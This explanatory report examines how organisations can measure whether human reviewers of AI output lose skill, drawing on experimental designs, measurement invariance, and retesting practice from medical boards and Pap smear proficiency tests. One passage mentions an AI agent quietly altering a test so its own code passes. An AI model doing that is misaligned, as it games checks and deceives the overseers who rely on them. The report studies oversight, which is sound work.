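Liu and colleagues also let participants skip problems and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. In the first experiment, people who had just lost access to the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. The researchers treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability. That claim seems too strong, since people who expect to fail have more reason to skip.

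Skipping explains only part of the gap, because the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, roughly 71% compared with 83% for the group without AI. But 13 minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 12 problems by hand, so the difference probably reflects missed practice as well as reduced effort. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was smaller and not statistically significant.

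In a test of reviewers, easy cases help distinguish low effort from lost skill because low effort lowers success on them much more. In the earlier illustration, a decline in skill of one standard deviation lowered success by less than three percentage points on easy cases and by 40 on fairly hard ones. If an engineer kept the skill but gave one case in five almost no attention, success would fall from 99% to about 80% on easy cases and from 70% to 56% on fairly hard ones. A more direct check is to offer a random half of the team a bonus for accuracy and see whether their scores return to the old level, which would show that they still had the skill.

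### Changes in stakes, format and cases

Scores may rise when pay or a licence starts to depend on them, because people try harder and prepare for that particular test. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards over Time* cites research on US states that used school tests for high-stakes decisions. Gains on those tests tended not to appear on the national assessment, NAEP, which has no consequences for pupils or schools. An organisation that attaches consequences to its main test can keep a second, low-stakes test with different cases and check whether scores on the two change together. Removing consequences could lower scores in a way that looks like lost skill.

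A new test format can do the same, as it did in NAEP's 1986 reading results. An organisation should run its bridge study when it makes the change, because it may not be able to estimate the effect later. Beaton and colleagues could not estimate the effect of NAEP's changed procedures from the data they already had.

The mix of cases matters most in data from everyday work, because no test blueprint holds it constant. Suppose reviewers find 80% of payment faults and 40% of encryption faults. If encryption faults grow from a quarter of the total to half, the overall rate falls from 70% to 60% with no change in skill. Calculating a rate for each type and combining the rates with the same weights every year corrects for this.

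It also helps to check other measures that a real loss of skill should have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes this argument about the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the share of patients with at least one adenoma fell significantly but the average number of adenomas per examination did not. A nonsignificant secondary result is weak evidence of no loss, but a decline is more convincing when it appears in several related measures than in only one.

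New kinds of AI error are harder to handle by reweighting because there is no earlier success rate to compare against. A reviewer may still spot missing permission checks as well as before, but not know how to recognise a test that an AI agent has quietly altered so that its own code passes. Whether that counts as a decline depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Keeping the meaning of a score constant

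A test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way each time. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* describes this as essential for reading a change in scores as a change in people. The paper cites research on depression by Fried and colleagues, in which several widely used questionnaires lacked measurement invariance when patients answered them repeatedly.

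*A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* lists four degrees of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. For a test of reviewers, they amount roughly to the following:

| Degree | What must stay the same over time |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which abilities the cases draw on |
| Weak | Also how strongly success on each case depends on ability |
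| Strong | Also how hard each case is for a person of given ability |
| Strict | Also how much chance variation each case has |

Comparing averages between years requires at least strong invariance. Suppose a case contains an obscure fault that reviewers once had to work out from the program's logic. Then the same fault causes a famous security breach, and engineers read about it. Reviewers whose ability hasn't changed now find the fault easily, so the case has become less difficult and strong invariance fails. The case may also now measure whether someone follows the news rather than how well they reason, in which case configural invariance fails too.

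Formal tests of invariance need far more people than most review teams have. A small organisation can still ask reviewers to explain how they reached their verdicts on repeated cases, and compare the explanations with those from earlier years. If reviewers used to reach a verdict by tracing the data through the program and now do it by recognising a name, the earlier and later scores aren't comparable, even if they are identical.

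### Two series for two questions

Equating removes differences in difficulty between test versions. An organisation needs this to tell whether its people have changed, but it also removes evidence that their work has become harder. Suppose a team's ability stays at 0.85 logits for three years while the average difficulty of the AI system's faults rises from 0 to 0.9 logits. The team's equated score stays flat, but its success rate on the system's faults falls from 70% to 49%.

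An organisation needs two series of results. The first tracks human ability using anchor cases and a fixed scale. The second uses a fresh sample of the AI system's current work each year, including its new kinds of error, and reports the share of faults found and the false-alarm rate without adjusting for difficulty. It shows whether reviewers are good enough for the AI they now oversee. If the budget allows, reviewers can judge half of the current cases with the usual checker running, to show how well people and tools perform together.

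NAEP has worked this way for decades. According to its governing board, NAGB, it kept a scaled-back version of its original design to preserve comparisons with the 1970s, while the content of the main assessment changed with school curricula. NAEP cautions against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the questions differ and one samples pupils by age, the other by grade. *NAEP Trends*, a study by the American Institutes for Research, found that the two series showed very similar trends between 1990 and 2009, with clear differences only in mathematics for younger pupils. Two series can therefore agree for so long that running both seems a waste of money. AI systems change much faster than school mathematics, so two series for reviewers will probably diverge sooner.

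| Fixed scale | Current cases | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Reviewers are improving and at least keeping pace with the AI system |
| Rising | Falling | Reviewers are improving, but the AI system's faults are becoming harder faster |
| Falling | Rising | Reviewers are losing skill, but the AI system's faults are becoming easier to find |
| Falling | Falling | Reviewers are losing skill and finding fewer of today's faults |

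When both series rise, the organisation should still check whether reviewers have seen the anchor cases before and whether the stakes have changed. When ability rises but results on current cases fall, more practice on familiar faults is unlikely to be enough. Reviewers may need training on the new faults, better tools or more time per case.

Falling scores on the fixed scale are easiest to ignore when results on current cases are rising, because daily work seems to be going well. The organisation should first check whether the lost points are all on anchor cases that have gone out of date. If they aren't, the team has less ability in reserve for the next system, whose faults may be harder to find.

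If performance falls on both sets of cases, lost skill is the obvious explanation, but low effort or the departure of good reviewers would also lower both. If performance on current cases falls by more than lost skill alone would explain, the work has also become harder.

This matches Chan and colleagues' distinction between an oversight gap that widens because capacity or the oversight achieved has fallen and one that widens because demand has risen. But neither series captures all of demand. If the AI system produces five times as many changes with the same kinds of fault, both series can stay level while reviewers run out of time to review them.

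### Designs that identify causes

According to NAEP, its trends are not designed to identify why performance changed, and the same is true of both series here. To learn whether the AI tool caused a decline, an organisation needs to know what would have happened without it.

The easiest preparation is to test people before they start using the tool, preferably twice, because no later analysis can replace this baseline. Two early tests show whether scores were already changing and how much people gain merely from having taken the test before.

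Periods without AI are also useful, but easy to misread. Performance normally drops on the day someone switches off a good tool. Trattner calls the difference between performance with and without the tool the *tool-removal cost*, and separates it from the effect of past use on later unaided performance. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people lose 20 percentage points when the tool is off, yet later score 70% unaided, the same as people who had practised by hand. A large drop on the first day is therefore no evidence of lost skill. Testing people unaided at the start and end of a month without AI is more informative. A quick recovery would suggest that they were rusty or unused to working alone.

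A *staggered rollout*, also known as a stepped-wedge design, compares people who already have a tool with people who are still waiting for it. The organisation assigns teams at random to groups that receive the tool at different times, and tests everyone unaided:

| Everyday work before each test | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No checker | Checker | Checker | Checker |
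| Group B | No checker | No checker | Checker | Checker |
| Group C | No checker | No checker | No checker | Checker |

Suppose group A's average d′ falls by 0.30 between the first two tests, and the averages for groups B and C each fall by 0.10. Something that affected everyone, such as a slightly harder test version, probably accounts for 0.10. The other 0.20 is the estimated effect of the checker. Without groups B and C, the organisation would have attributed the whole 0.30 to the checker.

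However, the comparison gets weaker as the rollout proceeds. Once the last group, C, has the checker, the organisation can compare only longer use with shorter use. If skill takes three years to fade and the rollout finishes in one, comparing people with and without the checker will miss most of the loss.

Randomising how people practise tests the suspected cause directly. Trattner's protocol assigns people to one of four activities. Some see the AI's verdict first, some see the evidence and commit to an answer before seeing the verdict, some practise without AI, and some do an unrelated task. All of them later judge new claims without AI, for example after one or two weeks. The conclusion depends on the comparison group. In the hypothetical example, people scored 70% whether they practised with AI or by hand, and 60% if they didn't practise. Practising with AI therefore made no difference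 compared with practising by hand, but added ten points compared with no practice. Even if the AI group had scored lower than the group that practised by hand, that wouldn't show that their skill had fallen below its starting level.

Random assignment matters because people who rely on AI may differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, participants who asked a simulated AI assistant for help did worse once it was removed, but they may have asked because they were already struggling. The study's statistical model linked later skill more strongly to how much of the reasoning people still did themselves than to how often they asked for help. This suggests that an organisation should record what its reviewers do themselves as well as how often they use the tool.

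Testing is a form of practice, so reviewers who take a demanding unaided test four times a year may keep skills that their untested colleagues lose. Their scores would then overstate their colleagues' ability. Trattner suggests randomising who takes an intermediate test. An organisation could test a random quarter of its reviewers only once every two years and see whether they do worse than the rest.

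### The study that Gan and Gan propose

Gan and Gan combine several of these designs. They propose measuring expertise before deployment, then giving a checking tool to clusters of teams in random order. Randomising by cluster makes it less likely that people with the tool influence those without it. During the rollout, researchers would record how much reviewers relied on the tool, practised and trained, and would repeatedly test them without the tool. The analysis would adjust for calendar time, because the share of teams with the tool grows over time.

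A separately randomised training programme would then test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline, if the researchers measure what people learned from it. If unaided skill stayed stable despite less practice, the researchers' assumption that unused skill fades would look doubtful for that task.

The study would have to be large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the squared d′ of reviewers without any practice or training falls by 0.37 in one period, about 15% of their skill. One test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8. If the errors are independent, a loss of that size over one period would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with around 36 reviewers, but detecting it reliably would take more.

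### Estimating how quickly skill fades

The same records can be used to estimate a *survival rate*, the share of skill that remains after a period without practice. Gan and Gan describe the process with one equation:

next skill = q × present skill + what practice and training add

Skill here is a reviewer's unaided d′ squared, minus the part that an untrained person would achieve. The survival rate, q, is the share of that skill a reviewer keeps each period without practice. If q is 0.85, a reviewer with a skill of 2.46 keeps 2.09 and needs practice worth 0.37 to stay level. Analysts estimate q by regressing each reviewer's score on the previous score and the recorded amounts of practice and training. If the tests are two periods apart, the coefficient on the previous score estimates q², so a coefficient of 0.72 means a survival rate of 0.85 per period.

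Errors in the scores would make this estimate of the survival rate too low, for the same reason that high scorers fall back towards the average. Suppose the true variance in skill between reviewers is 1.5 and the variance due to test error is 0.64 (0.8 squared). An ordinary regression would multiply the true survival rate of 0.85 by 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.64), or 0.70, and give about 0.60. The organisation would conclude that its reviewers lose 40% of their skill each period when they lose 15%.

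Gan and Gan's correction is to split the earlier test into two halves, score them separately, and use one half as what statisticians call an instrument for the other. Leaving practice and training aside for simplicity, the estimate becomes

q = covariance(next score, half B) / covariance(half A, half B)

Covariance measures how much two scores vary together across reviewers. Both halves reflect the same skill, but their chance errors are unrelated, so on average the errors don't affect the covariance. In the example, the covariance is 1.5 between the two halves and 1.275 (0.85 × 1.5) between half B and the next score. Dividing 1.275 by 1.5 gives the correct rate, 0.85.

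The correction fails if something affects both halves. A reviewer who slept badly will do worse on all the cases that day, and the bad night will show up in the regression as a lack of skill. Giving the halves on different days reduces this problem. Separately, keen reviewers may both practise more and learn faster, which would bias the estimated benefit of practice unless practice is assigned at random.

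The method also needs many observations. With 20 reviewers and a single interval between tests, the standard error of q in this example would be about 0.3, which is too large to tell slow fading from rapid loss. Ten intervals, or 200 reviewers from several organisations, would reduce it to about 0.1.

Departures further reduce the share of skill a team keeps. If individuals keep 85% of their skill each year and a quarter of them leave, the team keeps about 64% of what it had, assuming the leavers are typical. Practice, training and new staff have to make up the rest.

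## How professional boards retest practitioners year after year

US medical boards retest hundreds of thousands of working doctors, and have had to decide how often to test them and what to ask. Doctors need a *licence* to practise legally, but *certification* in a specialty such as radiology is a voluntary credential. *Continuing certification* is what a doctor must do to keep that credential. According to *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025), guidelines from the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), close to 800,000 doctors have maintained certification through its 24 member boards.

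Most of the boards once certified doctors for life, assuming they would keep up their knowledge. By the mid-2000s, all 24 issued certificates that expired, and doctors typically had to pass an exam about every ten years to renew them. Some doctors complained that the exam was impractical, costly and irrelevant to their work. Other critics thought ten years was too long to wait to find out that a doctor had fallen behind. The exam also didn't always show doctors where they were weak.

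In 2014, the American Board of Anesthesiology began sending its doctors a few questions at a time instead, and explaining each answer. By 2023, all 24 boards offered an alternative to the ten-year exam. The most common is *longitudinal assessment*, in which doctors answer small batches of questions over several years before the board decides whether they have passed. It is less burdensome than the exam and more frequent, which addresses the complaints of both sets of critics. It is also meant to teach doctors as well as measure them.

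### From question to decision in radiology

The American Board of Radiology (ABR) gives each participant a different set of questions. According to *Continuing Certification Update* (Houck, 2025), an algorithm offers questions at random, subject to the exam blueprint and the participant's type of certificate. ABR's *Part 3* adds that diagnostic radiologists can choose up to four areas of practice. Most participants must answer at least 52 questions a year. Each question is available for four weeks, and participants have one or three minutes to answer once they open it. The system then shows the correct answer, a short rationale and at least one reference.

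An answer counts only if the question is "scorable". At least 50 people must have answered it and at least ten must have rated it, and its statistics must be acceptable, as ABR explains. The raters are participants who volunteer to judge the questions they have just answered. Their average rating sets the share of correct answers that the board expects from someone who only just meets the standard. The score is

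score = share correct / average rating − 1

In Houck's example, a participant answers 80% correctly on questions whose average rating is 60%, so the score is 0.80 / 0.60 − 1, or 0.33. On easier questions, with an average rating of 70%, the same 80% would give 0.14. Passing requires a score of zero or more. Because participants get different questions, their pass marks differ, and in October 2020 they ranged from 50% to 83%, according to ABR's *How OLA Passing Standards and Cumulative Scores are Established*.

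The score covers the last 200 scorable questions, and the board updates it weekly. Kanal, Babcock and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on MP*, explain that a participant passes by reaching a score of zero at least once during the fifth year. Anyone below the standard in the fourth or fifth year can sit an exam instead.

Houck argues that using the latest 200 questions ties the score to current knowledge. But someone who answers 52 questions a year needs nearly four years to answer 200. If a radiologist's true success rate fell from 80% to 70% a year ago, only 52 of the 200 answers would reflect the fall, and the expected share correct would drop only to 77.4%. The standard error on 200 answers is about 2.8 points, so nobody could tell that drop from chance. The fifth-year rule also favours people slightly below the standard, because they need only one lucky week to meet it.

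### How the rules differ between boards

The table compares radiology with three other programmes. The family medicine rules come from *Preparing for the FMCLA or board exam*, a guide by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The internal medicine rules come from ABIM's *Your Assessment Options*. The rules for nurse anaesthetists come from *MAC Check (Replaces CPCA)* and *One Year of MAC Check* (2025), both by their national certification board, NBCRNA.

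| | Radiology | Family medicine | Internal medicine | Nurse anaesthetists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | At least 52 a year | Up to 100 a year | 120 a year, of which people can skip some | 25 a quarter, in 13 of 16 quarters |
| Time per question | 1 or 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 30 spare minutes a year | 1 minute, plus 5 spare minutes a quarter |
| Decision | During year five | By the end of year four | End of year five | End of year four |
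| If someone misses the standard | Exam | Exam | Exam within a year | Extra education, with no loss of certification |

All four programmes give feedback along the way, but they differ in how much help they allow. Internal medicine permits any resource except another person. Family medicine is also open-book, and Savoy (2025), in *Learning to succeed in the FMCLA and new 5-year cycle*, says this is deliberate because doctors also have to look things up during a visit. Such a test measures how well a doctor performs with references, which is closer to assisted than to unaided performance.

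ABR's *User Comments Help Improve OLA Experience* reports that radiology questions are supposed to test "walking-around knowledge", and that people averaged 26 seconds on a one-minute question and 43 seconds on a three-minute one. Nurse anaesthetists take a median of about 30 seconds per question. People who answer that fast are probably looking up very little.

The boards' policies on AI mostly protect the test questions. Wagner and Podgorsak (2024) explain in *AI/ChatGPT Will Not Be Used To Generate OLA or Exam Content* that radiologists agree not to share questions outside the system. Family doctors must attest that they are not putting exam questions into an AI search engine. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), the internal medicine board bans only copying full questions into AI tools, so an internist could apparently describe the problem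 to a tool in other words. If so, scores could rise from year to year because the tools had improved.

In *Re*, a letter to a family medicine journal, Hanna (2025) warned that doctors who use language models on these assessments are nearly certain to pass. Hanna suggested either bringing back an exam of unaided knowledge or writing questions about decisions under uncertainty for which the public would still rely on a doctor's expertise. The exam is closer to the unaided test that reviewers need.

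### The Angoff method

Boards commonly set a pass mark by asking practitioners to rate the exam questions, an approach known as the Angoff method. Cooke, in *Volunteer Gets Hands-On Knowledge of Angoff Process*, describes a panel for the radiology board's exams. Its members judge whether a minimally competent radiologist *would* answer each question correctly, not whether one *should*. The board averages their ratings to get the pass mark.

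Suppose five experienced engineers do this for a test of code reviewers:

| Fault in the change | Judges who say a minimally competent reviewer would find it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Rounding error in invoices | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Two processes overwriting each other's data | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Predictable encryption key | 2 of 5 | 40% |

If a test of 40 faults has an average rating of 70%, reviewers must find 28 to pass. On a harder test with an average rating of 60%, they would need only 24. To keep the standard the same, the required percentage has to change with the difficulty of the questions. The ophthalmology board's pass mark, for example, rose from 60% in 2018 to 65% in 2019, according to Diplomate Digest (2019).

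Judges can also estimate the percentage of minimally competent people who would succeed. Kanal and colleagues say the radiology board prefers yes/no ratings because they are easier to make and because judges who estimate percentages tend to put them too close to the average. But with yes/no ratings, if all five judges think a minimally competent reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a fault, all five may answer yes, and the rating will be 100%.

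The pass mark also depends on which judges set it. If judges' personal averages have a standard deviation of ten points, a pass mark based on five judges has a standard error of about 4.5 points, or nearly two cases out of 40. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* therefore recommends using more than one panel.

### Why a fixed standard differs from a ranking

A standard set this way is *criterion-referenced*, meaning it compares people with a required level of performance, not with one another. Everyone can pass, even people who score below average. ABIM sets its passing scores without a predetermined pass rate, according to its *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment*.

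Ranking reviewers against each other cannot detect a decline that affects them all equally. Suppose an organisation retrains the bottom tenth of its reviewers every year. If all the reviewers lost the same amount of skill, the ranking would not change, and the organisation would go on retraining the same number of people. Under a fixed standard, more reviewers would fail.

However, the standard may not stay fixed. The judges belong to the profession they are judging, and the word "would" means they must predict what their colleagues can do, so their predictions may fall if the whole profession gets worse. If the participant's share of correct answers in Houck's example fell from 80% to 70%, and the average rating of equally hard questions fell from 60% to 52.5%, the score would still be 0.33. ABIM deliberately revises its passing scores to reflect current expectations in each specialty. To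 detect a shared decline, an organisation should keep the first panel's ratings of its anchor cases and ask each new panel to rate some of those cases without seeing the old ratings.

### The nurse anaesthetists' trial

The best evidence on how the new format compares with the old comes from a randomised trial by the nurse anaesthetists' board. Choudhry, Muckle and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Assessments of Clinician Knowledge*, assigned 500 volunteers to the traditional three-hour test of 150 questions and 500 to a longitudinal version with 30 new questions a quarter for a year. From the second quarter, the longitudinal group also retried up to five questions they had missed. Both groups' questions came from the same bank, and the researchers put the scores on one Rasch scale, with 450 as the performance standard.

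| | Average score | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional test | 600 | 94.4% |
| Longitudinal, first answers | 563 | 85.7% |
| Longitudinal, latest answers | 649 | 91.8% |

The longitudinal group did worse on first answers, possibly because fewer of them had prepared. About 65% of them said they spent no time studying in a typical week, compared with 37% of the traditional group. The longitudinal group also had 60 seconds per question, while the traditional group had an average of 72. If preparation explains the gap, the longitudinal score may better reflect what people know on an ordinary day.

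Dropouts make the comparison less certain. The analysis included 441 of the 500 people assigned to the longitudinal version but only 338 of the 500 assigned to the traditional test. If the people who never took the traditional test were the least prepared, the average score of those who did would be too high.

The trial also can't show whether the two formats identify the same people as weak, because nobody took both. ABIM treats scores from its two formats as not comparable and reports them on different scales. This is consistent with the family medicine board's finding that question difficulty shifted when it changed format.

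### Do patients benefit?

*Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* cites older studies that link traditional recertification with better patient outcomes, but says research has yet to establish whether the link holds for longitudinal assessment, the newer format. Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM* reports on an article in which the internal medicine board claims more broadly that patients of certified doctors do better.

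Even if certified doctors get better results, retesting may not be the reason, because certification is voluntary and doctors who keep it may be more conscientious or work in better hospitals. Comparing certified with uncertified doctors also does little to show whether higher scores predict better care among the certified. The comparison of airport screeners' projection scores with their covert test results is a more direct check of whether scores predict performance.

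Practitioners' own reports are mixed. According to figures quoted by AAFP, 85% of family doctors looked for more information after answering questions, and 83% reported changing something in their practice. When the nurse anaesthetists were asked whether the longitudinal format had helped change how they practised, they gave an average rating of 2.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Neither result measures patient outcomes.

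### What practitioners object to

Longitudinal assessment is popular. According to ABIM's *News and Notes* (2026), 85% of the internists due for assessment in 2026 chose it over the ten-year exam. In the nurse anaesthetists' trial, 78% of those who had tried it wanted to keep it and 5% preferred the traditional test. But people may prefer it because it is less trouble, so its popularity isn't evidence that it measures them well.

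Some of the old complaints remain after the change. In *Another Take on the OLA for Maintaining Certification* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), a radiologist objects to paying a few hundred dollars a year for questions that arrive two at a time and often seem to be repeats. The radiologist also calls the time limits unrealistic, because radiologists at work look up what they don't know, even if that takes more than a minute. Savoy worried about finding time every quarter and about feeling test anxiety permanently instead of once a decade, but later came to see the format as useful for learning.

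After complaints from doctors, the internal medicine board raised its time limit per question from four minutes to five, starting in 2025. ACEHP Almanac (2024) reports that 22% of doctors in a 2023 survey were dissatisfied with the four-minute limit. In a later survey, the most common concern, which 42% raised, was that the limit restricted learning. The increase was reasonable for a test meant to teach, but it changed the conditions for doctors partway through a five-year cycle. The average answer took less than two minutes, so the effect on most scores was probably small. An organisation that made a similar change while tracking its reviewers would still need a bridge study to confirm that the effect was small.

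### Teaching and measuring at the same time

The trial's average score was highest when it counted people's latest answers. NBCRNA cites the rise from 563 to 649 as evidence that feedback and continued learning are valuable. Some of the rise probably did come from learning, since participants had seen the right answers and the reasons for them. However, only missed questions were repeated, so scores could rise but not fall.

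Suppose a participant gets 80 of the 120 new questions right, or 67%, and sees 15 of the 40 missed questions again. If they guessed at random among four options, they would get about four of those right and raise their score to 70%. If they remembered the answers to 12 of the 15, they would raise it to 77%, whether or not they could apply the same knowledge to a different patient.

Many boards use *clone questions*, variants that cover the same point with different details. The ABMS guidelines report that people are more likely to answer a missed question correctly when it, or a clone of it, returns. That finding is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because scores on missed questions can rise by chance. An engineer with a steady 70% chance of spotting any payment fault will miss 30% of them, then spot 70% of the clones of those missed faults without having learned anything.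 To measure learning, the boards would also have to bring back clones of questions that people had answered correctly, and count how many they now got wrong.

The ABMS guidelines acknowledge that some features of a good teaching test and a good measuring test are incompatible. Detailed feedback, repetition and freedom to answer anywhere suit teaching, but measurement favours secrecy, standard conditions and questions that people haven't seen.

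ABIM compromises by explaining each answer immediately, then locking the explanation until the question is retired, about three months after the quarter ends for scored questions. This helps protect the question, but the doctor has still learned from it. That learning is good for patients, and it means the scores describe doctors receiving continuing instruction, not how much the same doctors would have forgotten without it.

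An organisation can reduce the conflict between testing and teaching by using different cases for each. It can score only people's first answers to unfamiliar cases, and teach with separate practice cases that don't count towards anyone's score. The practice cases can come with full explanations and be repeated as often as people find useful.

### What would work for AI reviewers

Spreading the test over the year would suit AI review well. A reviewer who judges five unaided cases a month completes 60 a year, as many as in one long session, but a bad night's sleep affects only five of them. The team could also plot its monthly results on a control chart. The boards' practices of trying out new questions unscored and keeping a supervised exam in reserve would also work for AI review.

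Giving everyone a different set of cases would not work for a small team. The radiology board scores a question only after it has 50 answers and ten ratings, and a team of 30 could not supply that many answers. Even ABIM, a large board, doesn't offer its longitudinal assessment in four small specialties, including transplant hepatology, because the format needs many more questions than the exam and too few doctors hold those certificates. A small team would do better to have everyone judge the same few cases at about the same time, or to pool its testing with other organisations.

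The boards also update their tests more slowly than AI oversight would require. ABIM drops a question from the score if new guidelines have changed the answer, but it does a major review of its blueprints only about every five years. An AI system's typical faults can change with each new version, so a score based on the last four years of answers would mix results on faults from systems the organisation no longer uses with results on the faults its reviewers face now.

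The boards mostly test knowledge. A multiple-choice question describes a problem and lists possible answers, so the doctor knows there is something to decide. A code reviewer gets no such prompt, so an engineer who could answer any question about permission checks may still not notice when one is missing.

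## Performance tests for Pap smear readers, pilots and reactor operators

Some US regulators test people by having them do the job. Pap smear readers search glass slides for abnormal cells, airline pilots fly a simulator, and nuclear reactor operators deal with faults in a simulated control room. Like code reviewers, they have to notice a problem as well as know what to do about it.

### The ten-slide test

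In 1987, articles in the *Wall Street Journal* blamed missed cervical cancers on overworked and poorly trained laboratory staff. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that required periodic testing of everyone who reads Pap smears. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US laboratories, had to design the test. According to CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), the agency first proposed 20 slides twice a year with a pass mark of 80%. After receiving about 900 comment letters, it settled in 1992 on 10 slides once a year with a pass mark of 90%.

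Finding the slides took much longer. A national test needed an estimated 26,000 slides, and when the government advertised for a contractor to collect them in 1993, nobody applied. Maryland began testing in 1995, but the rest of the country had no approved test until 2005.

The rules haven't changed since. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*, as of August 2026, gives readers two hours for the ten slides. Anyone who scores below 90 must take another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must recheck every slide the person reads until that person passes a 20-slide test. After a third, they can't read Pap smears until they complete 35 hours of training and pass another 20-slide test.

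A correct answer earns ten points, and some near misses earn five. Calling a high-grade lesion or cancer normal loses the reader five points, so someone who makes that mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails. Calling a normal slide high-grade scores zero, so someone who makes only that mistake scores 90 and passes. A reader who is sure of nine slides and undecided about the tenth can therefore guarantee a pass by answering "high-grade".

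The table compares results from the first national test (*Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*) with the latest figures (CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*). Cytotechnologists are specialists who normally screen slides first. Pathologists are doctors who examine the slides that cytotechnologists find suspicious or, less often, screen slides themselves.

| | Failed first test, 2005 | Failed, 2025 |
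|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 7% | 3% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 10% | 3% |
| Pathologists working without one | 33% | 16% |
| Everyone | 9% of 12,831 | 3% of 8,535 |

If both columns count first attempts, the overall failure rate has fallen by almost two-thirds. Readers may have improved, but they have also had 20 years to get used to the test, and the test organisers now drop slides that too few readers get right. Some weak readers also left. Of the 1,177 people who failed the first test in 2005, 1,128 took the second, and only 60 of the 110 who failed that took the third. The medical director of one testing programme told a federal advisory panel that more people stop reading Pap smears after a failure than fail repeatedly, according to CLIAC's *Summary Report* (2006).

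### What ten slides can detect

George Nagy, a pathologist at New York's health department, told the same panel that ten slides cannot separate competent readers from incompetent ones. The arithmetic supports this. Ignoring the weighted scoring, a reader passes with at least nine right answers out of ten. If the chance of getting any one slide right is p, the chance of passing is

p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p)

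The first term is the chance of ten right answers and the second is the chance of exactly nine. The table gives the results for a good reader and a weak one, and for longer tests with the same 90% pass mark.

| Slides in the test | Reader who is right 95% of the time fails | Reader who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 8% | 21% |
| 40 | 5% | 8% |

Allowing a second ten-slide test gives a good reader a 99% chance of passing at least one of the two, but it also raises the weak reader's chance from 38% to 61%. Nagy considered passing a weak reader more serious than failing a good one, because the weak reader goes on reading patients' slides until the next round of testing. He proposed an initial test of 40 to 60 slides.

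The test is even less able to show whether one person has declined. Five years of annual tests include 50 slides. If a reader's accuracy fell from 95% in one five-year period to 85% in the next, the ten-point drop would have a standard error of about six points. A decade of testing could therefore easily miss a tripling of the reader's error rate.

Across the whole profession, however, enough people take the test to detect small changes in accuracy. If every reader's accuracy slipped from 98% to 95%, the pass rate would fall from 98% to 91%. With more than 8,000 people taking the test, the standard error of the pass rate is only about 0.2 points. The actual pass rate was 97% or 98% every year from 2015 to 2025, but this isn't good evidence against a general decline, because the organisers keep dropping slides that readers get wrong.

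Changes in small groups' pass rates are again mostly noise. The pass rate for pathologists working without a cytotechnologist fell from 92% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, but only 183 of them took the test in 2025, so that year's rate has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The rate had also ranged between 87% and 94% over the previous ten years.

### Does the test resemble the work?

The 1988 law required testing to take place under normal working conditions as far as practicable. Two consumer groups sued in 1993, arguing that the test gave people too much time. Cytotechnologists could read up to 100 slides in an eight-hour day, or 12.5 an hour, but the test allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour. A court agreed with the groups in 1995, and the agency proposed cutting the two hours to 45 minutes.

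Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments opposed the change. Commenters pointed out that 12.5 slides an hour was a maximum rather than a target, and that the test contained far more abnormal slides than ordinary work. An appeals court then allowed the agency to keep the original limit if it could explain the limit, and the agency did so in 2000. The test therefore measures how readers perform with plenty of time and many abnormal slides, so it probably overstates what they catch on a busy day.

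A government-funded study from the 1990s directly compared readers' test scores with their ordinary work. For each of 85 readers, a contractor re-examined 500 slides that the reader had already reported on, and compared the results with the reader's scores on a glass-slide test and a computer-based test. Scores on both tests correlated moderately with performance at work. This is encouraging for such short tests, though the test slides had not been tried on ordinary readers beforehand, and the correct answers for the 42,500 work slides had not been confirmed by three pathologists.

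The scoring may also have changed how people answer. Crothers and colleagues suspected that readers taking a graded test would raise more false alarms, meaning they would call more normal or benign slides high-grade or cancerous. They compared an ungraded educational programme from 2000 to 2005 with the graded test from 2006 to 2011. The false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.4% for normal slides and from 0.6% to 0.9% for slides showing herpes. But pathologists' overall rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, and cytotechnologists' overall rate barely changed.

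One likely reason is that most pathologists take the test with a cytotechnologist's help. A pathologist who normally works with a cytotechnologist receives slides that a cytotechnologist has already marked, and can see that person's answers. One test provider told the advisory panel that pathologists gave the same answer as their cytotechnologist 90% of the time.

The mix of slides had also changed. The easy yeast slides made up 15% of the answers in the educational programme and 31% in the test. With the earlier mix, the test's overall false-alarm rate would have been about 1.2% instead of 0.9%. The rate in the educational programme was 1.0%. This suggests that readers became somewhat more inclined to flag slides. The evidence is weak, though, because the earlier figures include joint answers by whole laboratories, which contained fewer false alarms. The researchers' statistical analysis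 also showed no significant overall difference between the two periods.

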